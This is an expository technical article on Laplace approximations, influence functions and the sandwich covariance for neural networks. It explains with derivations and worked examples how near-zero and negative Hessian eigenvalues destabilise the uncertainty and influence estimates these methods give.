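# Laplace approximations and influence functions for predictive uncertainty, and why ill-conditioned Hessians make them break down

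## How curvature turns a trained model into uncertainty and influence estimates

The Laplace approximation and the influence function are two statistical methods for analyzing a trained neural network. The Laplace approximation estimates how uncertain the network's parameters are, and uses this to estimate how uncertain a given prediction is. The influence function estimates how the parameters, or a prediction, would change if a given training example had slightly more weight, slightly less, or none. Neither method requires retraining the network. Both use the curvature of the training loss, which is how sharply the network's total error on its training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

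The data constrain the parameters tightly in directions where the loss rises steeply, and loosely where it barely rises, because there other parameter values would fit the data almost as well. To quantify this, Laplace approximations and influence functions both invert the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessians of large trained networks are ill-conditioned, meaning that their largest eigenvalues (curvatures along particular directions, defined below) are many times their smallest, and very many of the small ones lie near zero. Inverting such a matrix turns a tiny curvature into an enormous number, and a small error in that curvature into an enormous error in the result.

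Pierre-Simon Laplace devised his approximation in the eighteenth century. MacKay (1992) used it in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* to put error bars on the parameters and outputs of neural networks. Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how much a few odd data points can change an estimate. Frank Hampel introduced them in 1974, and Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed them for regression around 1980. Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

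### The loss and its curvature

Write $f(x,\theta)$ for the output of a network with input $x$ and parameters $\theta$, a vector of $d$ numbers. The training data are $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, a measure of how badly the network's output misses $y_i$. The training loss is the sum

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta),$$

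and $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters at which training stops. Koh and Liang average over the examples instead of summing, so their Hessian is smaller by a factor of $n$. The factors of $n$ cancel by the time either convention yields an estimate of what happens when an example goes missing.

The gradient $\nabla L$ is the vector of the $d$ first derivatives of the loss, one slope per parameter. The Hessian $H$ is the $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives at $\hat\theta$, and its $(j,k)$ entry is how fast the slope along parameter $j$ changes as parameter $k$ changes. Because $H$ is symmetric, it has $d$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_d$, with $Hu_j=s_ju_j$. The eigenvalue $s_j$ is the curvature of the loss along $u_j$, so a step of length $t$ from a minimum in that direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 s_jt^2$. A direction is flat when $s_j$ is near zero.

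In these directions the inverse is easy to write down. It has the same eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue becomes its reciprocal:

$$H^{-1}=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{s_j}\,u_ju_j^{\top}.$$

Every formula in the rest of this section contains $H^{-1}$, and so every one of them contains the reciprocals $1/s_j$.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher information

At a perfect minimum no eigenvalue of $H$ can be negative, since a negative one would mean a direction in which the loss still falls. Network training rarely stops at a perfect minimum, and the Hessians that researchers compute do have negative eigenvalues. The usual repair is to replace $H$ with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN, which comes from applying the chain rule twice. For a network with several outputs $f_1,\dots,f_C$, the Hessian of the loss on one example splits into two pieces:

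$$\nabla^2\ell_i=J_i^{\top}\Lambda_iJ_i+\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f_c}\,\nabla^2 f_c(x_i,\hat\theta).$$

Here $J_i$ is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each parameter, and $\Lambda_i$ is the small $C\times C$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For half the squared error, $\Lambda_i$ is the identity matrix. For cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, it is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$, where $p$ is the vector of the network's class probabilities. The remaining sum contains the curvature of the network itself, weighted by how wrong its outputs are. The GGN drops this sum and adds up $J_i^{\top}\Lambda_iJ_i$ over the examples, as in the formula in *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023).

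The term that the GGN drops from the Hessian is zero in two cases. One is when the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is zero on every example, as happens when a regression network fits its data exactly. The other is when the outputs are linear in the parameters. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that the GGN has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs. Squared error and cross-entropy both meet that condition, even though neither is convex in the parameters of a deep network. The GGN can still have zero eigenvalues, so it removes negative curvature but not flatness.

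The Fisher information matrix arrives at much the same object from probability theory. Treat the network's output as a probability distribution over labels, draw a label from that distribution, take the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the parameters, and multiply that gradient by its own transpose. The Fisher matrix is the expected value of this product, summed over the training inputs. For the common losses it equals the GGN exactly, and Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, a survey of Laplace methods with a software library, use the two names interchangeably. A close relative, the empirical Fisher, uses the labels actually present in the training data in place of labels drawn from the model:

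$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)^{\top}.$$

The resemblance between the empirical Fisher and the Fisher matrix has caused much confusion, because the two can differ widely. If a regression model fits all its examples perfectly, every $\nabla\ell_i$ is zero, so the empirical Fisher is zero, but the Fisher matrix is not. The distinction matters below because the empirical Fisher is the middle factor of the sandwich covariance.

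### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation belongs to Bayesian statistics, in which a probability distribution over the parameters expresses how plausible each setting is. The prior $p(\theta)$ expresses this before any data come in, and the posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$ afterwards. Bayes's rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the probability of the training labels under $\theta$. The ordinary training loss fits into this scheme with little change. Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the labels, squared error is the same thing for Gaussian noise, and weight decay, the common penalty on large parameters, is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior around zero. With $\lambda$ for the precision of that prior (one over its variance),

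$$-\log p(\theta\mid D)=L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

So training a network with weight decay means searching for the peak of a posterior, whether or not its builders intended a Bayesian method.

The constant in this formula requires an integral over all $d$ parameters, which nobody can compute for a real network. Laplace's device is to replace the negative log-posterior with a quadratic, for which the integral is easy. Let $\hat\theta$ be the peak of the posterior, and expand to second order around it:

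$$-\log p(\theta\mid D)\approx \text{constant}+a^{\top}(\theta-\hat\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}(H+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The vector $a$ is the gradient at $\hat\theta$. At a peak the gradient is zero, so the linear term disappears and only the quadratic one remains. Taking the exponential of minus a quadratic gives the bell curve of a Gaussian distribution, and matching terms gives its mean and covariance:

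$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N\!\left(\hat\theta,\;(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\right).$$

With a flat prior, $\lambda=0$ and the covariance is $H^{-1}$. The formulas below assume this case; a prior with $\lambda>0$ changes each $s_j$ to $s_j+\lambda$. The standard deviation along the direction $u_j$ is $1/\sqrt{s_j}$, so a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 0.01 gives one of 10.

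Because the loss is a sum, adding a second data set of the same size and kind roughly doubles $H$ and roughly halves the variance, so uncertainty falls with more evidence, as it should. The method is also practical because it requires no change to training. Daxberger and colleagues stress that a user can add it to a finished network, even one downloaded from elsewhere, without changing the network's parameters. The same quadratic also gives an estimate of the missing constant, the marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the model as a whole. Practitioners use this estimate to choose $\lambda$ without a separate validation set.

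Uncertainty about parameters is of little interest by itself, because nobody asks a network for its weights. To carry it over to a prediction, the linearised Laplace approximation expands the network to first order around $\hat\theta$. For a single output, with $g=\nabla_\theta f(x,\hat\theta)$ as the gradient of the prediction at input $x$,

$$f(x,\theta)\approx f(x,\hat\theta)+g^{\top}(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

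This is linear in $\theta$, and a linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]\approx g^{\top}H^{-1}g=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(u_j^{\top}g)^2}{s_j}.$$

Each term grows with the prediction's sensitivity to direction $u_j$ and shrinks as the data constrain that direction more tightly. A prediction is therefore uncertain when it depends on directions that the training data constrain only weakly. A flat direction adds no uncertainty to a prediction whose gradient has no component along it, so the same network's predictions can be more uncertain for some inputs than for others.

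In regression, the user then adds the variance of the label noise, which no amount of training data removes. In classification, the Gaussian describes the network's raw outputs, and the user carries the uncertainty through their conversion into probabilities by random sampling or a closed-form approximation. One could also skip the linear expansion, draw parameter vectors from the Gaussian over parameters and run the network with each. MacKay proposed the linear approach, which suits the GGN because, as Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023) note in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, the GGN is the exact Hessian of the linearised model.

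### The influence function

The influence function needs no prior and no probabilities. Give each training example a weight $w_i$ and consider the weighted loss $L(\theta,w)=\sum_i w_i\ell_i(\theta)$. Ordinary training has every weight equal to 1, raising a weight makes an example count for more, and setting it to 0 deletes the example. The trained parameters satisfy

$$\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta,w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)=0.$$

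These are $d$ equations in $d$ unknowns, and they tie $\hat\theta$ to the weights without giving an explicit formula for it. The implicit function theorem of calculus handles this situation. If the equations are smooth, and if the matrix of their derivatives with respect to $\theta$ is invertible at the solution, then for weights near 1 there is exactly one smooth function $\hat\theta(w)$ that passes through the current solution and keeps satisfying them. The matrix in question is the Hessian. Differentiating the condition with respect to $w_i$ gives

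$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i}+\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence of example $i$ on the parameters. A gradient step on example $i$ alone would move the parameters in the direction $-\nabla\ell_i$, and $H^{-1}$ makes that movement larger in directions where the rest of the data constrain them less. Koh and Liang describe the same formula as a single Newton step, which would reach the new minimum exactly if the loss were quadratic.

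To estimate what deletion does, lower $w_i$ from 1 to 0 and assume that the response stays proportional all the way:

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

A one-parameter model shows how accurate the influence formula can be in a well-behaved case. The model predicts the same number $a$ for every input, with loss $\tfrac12(y_i-a)^2$ on example $i$. Training on $n$ examples sets $\hat a$ to the mean of the labels, and the Hessian of the summed loss is $n$. The formula gives a shift in the mean of $(\hat a-y_i)/n$ when example $i$ is deleted, while the true shift is $(\hat a-y_i)/(n-1)$. The estimate is therefore 10% too small with ten examples and 0.1% too small with a thousand.

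The chain rule carries the result over to predictions. The influence of example $i$ on the prediction at $x$ is

$$\frac{df(x,\hat\theta)}{dw_i}=-g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)=-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(u_j^{\top}g)\,(u_j^{\top}\nabla\ell_i)}{s_j},$$

and using the gradient of a test loss in place of $g$ gives the influence on that loss. The algebra differs from the Laplace variance in one respect. There the prediction's gradient appears twice; here it appears once, together with the gradient of a training example. Influence can therefore have either sign, and contributions from different directions can cancel. Replacing an example with an altered version, say one with its label corrected, amounts to removing the old one and adding the new one, so the estimated effect is $-H^{-1}$ times the difference of their gradients.

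An experiment by Koh and Liang shows what the inverse Hessian contributes. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from sevens, picked a test image of a seven, and computed the influence of every training image on its loss. When they left $H^{-1}$ out of the formula, every training image of a seven appeared to help and every training image of a one appeared to harm. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a positive inner product and only the labels determined the sign. With $H^{-1}$ included, many training sevens were harmful, including one so unlike the test image that it made the model less likely to classify the test image as a seven. Dropping the inverse therefore changes the answer even for a small convex model, which matters for large networks, where the inverse is hard to trust.

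A user rarely needs $H^{-1}$ itself, only its product with a vector. For one test prediction, the user computes $v=H^{-1}g$ once, then takes the inner product of $v$ with the loss gradient of each training example. The vector $v$ minimises $\tfrac12 v^{\top}Hv-g^{\top}v$, so an iterative method such as conjugate gradients can find it using only products of $H$ with trial vectors. Automatic differentiation computes each product in about the time of an ordinary gradient, without forming $H$. This made it feasible for Koh and Liang to apply influence functions to neural networks.

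### Resampled data and the sandwich covariance

Influence functions describe one change to the training data at a time, but applying them to many random changes gives a measure of uncertainty. Bradley Efron's bootstrap estimates how much a fitted model depends on which examples happened to be sampled. It draws $n$ examples from the training set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the model. It repeats this many times and uses the spread of the resulting predictions as the estimate. For a neural network, this means training from scratch dozens of times.

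Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, observed that influence functions can stand in for the refitting, and built on this an auditing method, resampling uncertainty estimation. A bootstrap sample is only another choice of weights, with $w_i$ equal to the number of times example $i$ came up. Applying the first-order response to all the weights at once gives

$$\theta^{*}\approx\hat\theta-H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-1)\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

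The rest is a calculation of variance. Each count $w_i$ has mean 1 and variance $1-1/n$, and any two counts have covariance $-1/n$, since an example that comes up often leaves fewer draws for the others. At a minimum of $L$ the example gradients add up to zero, and that makes all the terms in $1/n$ cancel. What remains is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\theta^{*}]\approx H^{-1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i\,\nabla\ell_i^{\top}\right)H^{-1}.$$

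Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance: two slices of $H^{-1}$ with the empirical Fisher between them. The corresponding variance of a prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x,\theta^{*})]\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i\right)^2,$$

which is the sum, over all training examples, of the squared influence of each on the prediction. A prediction is unstable, on this measure, if individual examples have a strong hold on it. The inverse also enters twice. Along $u_j$ the Laplace variance is $1/s_j$, whereas the sandwich variance is $\sum_i(u_j^{\top}\nabla\ell_i)^2/s_j^2$, so a small curvature divides the result twice over unless the example gradients are small in the same direction.

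### What the derivations assume

All three constructions assume that $\hat\theta$ is a true minimum, but training usually stops short of one. If some gradient remains at $\hat\theta$, the linear term in Laplace's expansion does not vanish, and the quadratic has its minimum at $\hat\theta-H^{-1}\nabla L$ instead of at $\hat\theta$, where the Gaussian is centred. For influence functions, Koh and Liang showed that a Newton step from an unfinished solution is the sum of the usual influence term and $-H^{-1}\nabla L$, which is the same whichever example is reweighted. The influence term therefore still ranks the examples correctly to first order, but it no longer gives the total change that retraining would bring. Schulam and Saria formally avoid the need for a true minimum by assuming only that the leftover gradient stays constant as the example weights change. However, nothing makes a real training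 run on new data stop at a point with that same gradient, so the result corresponds less closely to retraining.

The Hessian must also be invertible. The Laplace approximation further requires it to be positive definite, which means that every eigenvalue is above zero. A negative eigenvalue would imply a negative variance, and a zero eigenvalue with a flat prior would imply a Gaussian of infinite width, which is not a probability distribution. The implicit function theorem allows negative eigenvalues, but $\hat\theta$ is then a saddle point and the formula describes how that saddle point moves, which is not useful. Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex loss to exclude such cases, and Bae and colleagues assume a strongly convex one, so that each weighting of the training data has a single best solution. Deep networks satisfy neither assumption. They have many minima, and the theorem describes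 only the one nearest the current parameters, while a fresh training run may reach another. Laplace's Gaussian likewise covers only one peak of a posterior that may have many. To make the matrix invertible, practitioners use the GGN and damping, which adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue before inversion.

Finally, the changes must be small enough for the expansions to hold, and how small depends on the construction. Deleting one of $n$ examples from a large data set is a modest change, unless that example is unusually important. A bootstrap sample is a much larger change because it alters most of the weights at once. Its vector of weight changes has length about $\sqrt n$, compared with 1 for a single deletion. The Laplace approximation doesn't change the data, but its quadratic has to match the loss over the whole width of the Gaussian, which is about $1/\sqrt{s_j}$ along each $u_j$.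 The quadratic therefore has to remain accurate further from $\hat\theta$ in flatter directions.

### Plausible parameters and hypothetical data

The Laplace approximation and the sandwich covariance both yield a variance for each prediction, but they measure different kinds of uncertainty. The Laplace approximation holds the data fixed and describes which parameter settings remain plausible given those examples and the assumed noise. The sandwich covariance estimates how much the fitted model would change if the same fitting procedure were applied to another sample of the same kind. A hospital could use the Laplace variance to judge how well its records determine a patient's risk, and the sandwich variance to judge whether a similar hospital across town would have ended up with the same model.

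The two numbers agree when the model's assumed probabilities are correct and the data are plentiful. The empirical Fisher then approaches the true Fisher matrix, which in turn approximates $H$, so the sandwich $H^{-1}HH^{-1}$ reduces to $H^{-1}$. A small extension of the earlier model shows how the two numbers can differ. Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B, and the model predicts a number $a$ for A and $b$ for B, with loss $\tfrac12(y-f)^2$, which assumes noise of variance 1. The training data contain 100 examples of A and one of B, so the Hessian is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1.

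| Situation | Laplace variance | Sandwich variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for A, labels scatter with variance 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Prediction for A, labels scatter with variance 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Prediction for B, one example, fitted exactly | 1 | 0 |

For A, the sandwich variance is better when the noise assumption is wrong, because it uses the model's actual errors, whereas the Laplace variance uses the assumed noise. For B, the sandwich variance is badly wrong. The model fits its only example of B perfectly, so that example's gradient is zero, which makes its estimated influence and the variance zero too. Yet nothing else determines $b$, and retraining without the example would leave $b$ at its starting value. An actual bootstrap would omit the example in about 37 per cent of its samples, but the first-order formula does not capture the effect of omitting it. The Laplace variance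 of 1 is a much better measure of how uncertain B remains given the data.

Large networks often fit most of their training data almost exactly, so the case of B matters in practice. A small sandwich variance can arise either because many examples agree or because the network has memorised a few.

### Working with a Hessian too large to store

A network with ten million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries. Storing them at four bytes each takes 400 terabytes, and inverting the matrix takes about $10^{21}$ operations. Practitioners who need an explicit covariance therefore keep only part of the curvature matrix, and they nearly always use the GGN instead of the Hessian.

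The crudest approximation of the curvature matrix, one of the variants in *The fine print on tempered posteriors*, keeps only the average eigenvalue and so treats all directions alike. A diagonal approximation keeps each parameter's curvature and discards interactions between parameters. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, keeps the interactions within each layer and drops those between layers. It approximates each layer's block of the matrix as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes these as the outer product of the activations that enter the layer and the outer product of the gradients at its pre-activations, the values just before the nonlinearity. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the factorization replaces $10^{12}$ entries with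 two million, and each factor can be inverted separately. James Martens and Roger Grosse devised K-FAC in 2015 to speed up training, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits Ritter and colleagues with bringing it to the Laplace approximation in 2018. A refinement, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and re-estimates their eigenvalues.

Last-layer methods treat everything below the final linear layer as fixed and compute the curvature of that layer alone. Daxberger and colleagues note that, for this layer, the GGN coincides with the Hessian and the linearised prediction is exact, though any uncertainty about the features that feed the layer is lost. Low-rank methods keep the largest eigenvalues with their eigenvectors and set the others to zero, so the inverse in the discarded directions depends only on the prior or the damping.

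## What near-zero eigenvalues do to the two formulas

The Hessian's smallest eigenvalues dominate its inverse. Trained networks have millions of small eigenvalues, and these affect the Laplace variance and the sandwich variance very differently.

### Measured spectra

In 2016 and 2017, Levent Sagun and colleagues plotted histograms of the Hessian eigenvalues of trained classifiers. Most of the eigenvalues clustered near zero, with a few much larger outliers, often one per class. The networks were tiny. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) describes one with two hidden layers of 30 units, trained on synthetic data, and another with a single hidden layer of 70 units, trained on handwritten digits. It was unclear whether the pattern would hold in networks thousands of times larger.

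Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same pattern in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, trained on 50,000 images. He approximated the Hessian's spectrum with the Lanczos method, which uses repeated products of the matrix with a vector. There were about as many outliers as classes, and a large concentration of eigenvalues at zero. Some eigenvalues were negative, although he had trained the network for hundreds of passes through the data and had picked its initial learning rate from 100 candidates.

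Garrod and Keating (2026), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, explain why the number of classes keeps appearing. Late in training, a classifier tends to map all the examples of a class to nearly the same internal features, which is called neural collapse. In a simplified network whose first features are free variables, they prove that the eigenvectors with non-zero curvature are products of class averages, so the number of classes determines how many there can be. Depth can also create structure. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives a gap between dominant and bulk eigenvalues in networks of purely linear layers, and attributes it to their depth.

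The most detailed measurement for language models comes from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a transformer on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 150 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to and from internal features. A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the possible next tokens, and this one had 8,192 of them. In the runs with small and medium batches, the spectrum had about that many large eigenvalues, most of them belonging to the final layer. In the long tail after them, the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of the GGN was roughly proportional to $1/i^{0.96}$, so an eigenvalue ten times further down the list was about nine times smaller. For the Hessian itself, the exponent was nearer 0.65. The spectrum barely changed over the second half of training.

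This tail has no gap, so anyone who separates the steep directions from the flat ones has to choose the cutoff. The tail also had no visible end. Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 Lanczos steps, storing 750 gigabytes of vectors across 16 processors. By their rule of thumb, this resolves eigenvalues down to about one part in 1.5 million of the largest. Any eigenvalues below that are unknown, so the true ratio of largest to smallest may be far greater than a million.

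Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, analyzed a much larger model, an open OpenAI language model with 120 billion parameters, but had enough compute for only ten steps. By the same rule of thumb, ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest. Their spectrum therefore roughly shows the extreme eigenvalues but almost nothing about those near zero.

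### A model with one steep and one flat direction

Two parameters are enough to show what such a spectrum does to an inverse. Take a model that is linear in its parameters, with label noise of variance 1 and loss $\tfrac12(y-f)^2$. It has four training examples. In the basis of the Hessian's eigenvectors, the gradients of its predictions on them are

$$(5,\,0.05),\quad(5,\,-0.05),\quad(-5,\,0.05),\quad(-5,\,-0.05).$$

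The Hessian is the sum of the outer products of these vectors. The cross terms cancel, so the eigenvalues are $4\times5^2=100$ and $4\times0.05^2=0.01$. The examples vary 100 times as much along the first direction as along the second, and because the curvature depends on the square of this variation, it is 10,000 times as large along the first.

If a test input's gradient has length 1 and points along one of the two directions, the input's Laplace variance with damping $\lambda$ is $1/(s+\lambda)$. The last column of the table gives this variance for the flat direction when the user misestimates its curvature as 0.001 instead of 0.01.

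| Damping $\lambda$ | Steep direction | Flat direction | Flat direction, curvature misestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 99 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The estimate is off by 0.009. An error of that size would change the variance in the steep direction by less than one part in ten thousand, but it multiplies the undamped variance in the flat direction by ten. If the estimate had been $-0.001$, the variance would have been $-1{,}000$.

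With damping of 1, the error in the curvature barely changes the variance, which is 0.99 or 1.00. But the variance is then close to $1/\lambda$ whatever the curvature is, so the user has in effect chosen it by choosing $\lambda$. With damping of 0.0001, the variance depends on the data, but also on every mistake in measuring the curvature. No value of $\lambda$ avoids this tradeoff, because $1/(s+\lambda)$ is equally sensitive to a true change in $s$ and to an error in $s$.

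The effect on a prediction depends on its gradient. A prediction whose gradient has only a tenth of its length along the flat direction has an undamped variance of about 1.01, and the flat direction contributes all but 0.01 of that. At each of the four training inputs, the variance is only 0.5, with 0.25 from each direction. The flat direction is flat because the training gradients have such small components along it, so for inputs like these the small numerator offsets the small denominator. The misestimate upsets this balance and raises the variance from 0.5 to 2.75, which is impossible for a least-squares fit because its variance at a training input cannot exceed the noise variance of one label.

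Errors of this size are easy to make. Granziol and Juarev compute Hessian-vector products by taking the gradient at two nearby points and dividing the difference by the distance between them. For a vector of length 1, they estimate a typical error of around $10^{-5}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and around $10^{-2}$ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. The bfloat16 error is as large as the smaller eigenvalue in the example.

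Structural shortcuts can be worse. Granziol and Juarev also tested discarding the interactions between layers, as K-FAC does. On a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the error in the resulting products averaged 94% of the true products' length. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write code, the directions of the products were, on average, almost unrelated to the true ones. The test used the full Hessian, so it does not measure the error for the GGN, but it leaves little reason to trust the small eigenvalues of a layer-by-layer approximation.

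### Where flat directions come from

A curvature of 0.01 may arise in several ways, and not all of them make a prediction uncertain.

The simplest cause of near-zero eigenvalues is having too few constraints for the number of parameters. Each training example adds one term $J_i^{\top}\Lambda_iJ_i$ to the GGN, of rank at most the number of outputs, so the rank of the whole GGN is at most the number of examples times the number of outputs. In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, Papyan (2019) writes the GGN as a matrix times its own transpose, with one column for each pairing of an example with a class, so its rank is at most the number of columns. For VGG11 on a ten-class problem, there are 500,000 columns and 28 million parameters, so at least 98% of the GGN's eigenvalues are exactly zero.

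Flat directions of this kind leave some predictions undetermined by the training data. Miani's doctoral thesis on Bayesian deep learning, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), illustrates this with the straight line $\theta_1x+\theta_2$ and a single data point, $y=1$ at $x=\tfrac13$. Every pair $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ with $\theta_1+3\theta_2=3$ fits perfectly. Moving along this set of solutions by the step $(3,-1)$ changes the prediction at $x$ by $3x-1$, which is 0 at the data point, 2 at $x=1$ and 29 at $x=10$. This is an example of underdetermination, where many parameter settings fit the training data equally well but predict differently on some input. Miani proves that for linear models, the posterior covariance in such directions equals the prior covariance, because the data add no information about them.

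Having fewer outputs than parameters cannot explain the language model's near-zero eigenvalues, though. Meterez and colleagues computed their products over 10 million tokens with 8,192 outputs each, which limits the rank only to about 80 billion, and the model has about 170 million parameters. The data could in principle constrain every direction, but the spectrum still has a tail of near-zero eigenvalues. The same happens in the two-parameter example. Its four examples all constrain nearly the same combination of parameters, so one direction is almost free and the smaller eigenvalue is tiny but not zero.

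In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) proposes a different explanation for why eigenvalues cluster. In this account, an ordinary network is close to a reference configuration whose Hessian is highly symmetric and has many exactly flat directions. Changing the architecture, the data or the measure of distance between parameters exposes this reference configuration, and returning to the original network breaks the symmetry and produces the observed clusters. The analysis covers transformers and the GGN as well as simpler networks, and includes invariances of the Hessian that the ordinary symmetries of the weights do not explain.

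Flat directions caused by ordinary weight symmetries are harmless by comparison. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weight $b$ and halving its outgoing weight $a$ changes nothing. When $bx$ is positive, an input $x$ gives the output $abx$, whose gradient with respect to $(a,b)$ is $(bx,ax)$. A small step along $(a,-b)$ therefore changes the output by $abx-abx=0$ to first order. Every prediction's gradient has zero component along this direction, so the direction adds nothing to the Laplace variance as long as the damping is positive.

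Miani keeps these two kinds of flatness apart. With a symmetry, different parameters give the same function everywhere, while with too little data they need only agree on the training inputs. A large count of near-zero eigenvalues mixes the two, so it overstates how much a network leaves open. (The symmetry is harmless only for linearised predictions. From $a=b=1$, a straight step to $(1+t,1-t)$ changes the product to $1-t^2$, so a user who samples parameters from a wide Gaussian and runs the full network will change its outputs after all.)

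Near-certain outputs are a third source of small curvature. In a classifier that uses softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities, the matrix $\Lambda_i=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ shrinks towards zero as one probability approaches 1. With two classes and a single score, the log-odds of the correct class, the matrix reduces to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.001 when it gives the correct class a probability of 0.999. If the model in the example were a classifier this confident about all four inputs, the eigenvalues would be 0.1 and 0.00001 instead of 100 and 0.01. Even the steep direction would then have an undamped Laplace variance of 10.

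Part of the small curvature in a well-trained classifier comes from confidence rather than a lack of data. When the classifier gives the correct label probability $p=0.999$, the log-odds are about 6.9 and the curvature of the loss in the log-odds is about 0.001, which gives a Laplace standard deviation of about 32 for a single example. Under the quadratic approximation, lowering the log-odds by 32 raises the loss on that example by about 0.5, but the actual increase is about 25 because the classifier is now confidently wrong. The loss is flat toward greater confidence and steep in the other direction, and a second derivative taken far out on the flat side doesn't capture the steep rise.

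### Negative eigenvalues

Any negative eigenvalues in the Hessian must come from the part that the GGN drops, which is the curvature of the network weighted by its errors. Papyan measured the two parts separately for VGG11 and found that the outliers came from the GGN, while most of the bulk came from the error-weighted part, whose spectrum on test data was almost perfectly symmetric about zero. In a direction where the GGN is zero, this part is about as likely to make the total curvature negative as positive. Sagun and colleagues had suggested that it might be negligible after training, but it never was in Papyan's experiments.

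We can work out the ReLU unit by hand. Set $a=b=1$, keep all inputs positive and use the squared loss. The GGN has zero curvature along the symmetry direction, so the Hessian's curvature there comes entirely from the error-weighted part, which contributes $\sum_i(y_i-f(x_i))x_i$. This is minus the slope of the loss with respect to each of the two weights. At a true minimum, both the slope and the curvature along this direction are zero. If training stops while the slope is still 0.01, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of $-0.01$. This eigenvalue indicates that training is unfinished and has no bearing on how uncertain any prediction is. Yet with damping of exactly 0.01, the formulas would divide by zero, and slightly more damping would produce an enormous positive variance.

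Meterez and colleagues found large negative eigenvalues after rescaling the Hessian the way the Adam optimiser rescales its steps. The corresponding eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of layer, and the researchers suspect that units that rarely activate are the cause. The extremely large negative eigenvalues that Granziol and Juarev found in the 120-billion-parameter model are harder to interpret. Granziol and Juarev suggest that the model has not memorised the text on which they measured the loss. But they used short Wikipedia passages without knowing what the model had been trained on, and a Hessian can have negative eigenvalues when it is not computed at the minimum of the model's own training loss.

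### Why the sandwich variance vanishes in flat directions

With damping, flat directions add less to the sandwich variance than to the Laplace variance, even though the sandwich variance uses the inverse Hessian twice.

Suppose that each of the four fitted errors has size 1, in line with the assumed noise. (Errors of $1,-1,-1,1$, in the order in which the examples appear above, are consistent with a least-squares minimum.) Each example's loss gradient is then plus or minus the gradient of its prediction, and the empirical Fisher is equal to $H$. Along a direction of curvature $s$, the damped sandwich variance is

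$$\frac{1}{s+\lambda}\;s\;\frac{1}{s+\lambda}=\frac{s}{(s+\lambda)^2}.$$

| Damping $\lambda$ | Laplace, flat direction | Sandwich, flat direction | Sandwich, steep direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99 | 98 | 0.0100 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 25 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |

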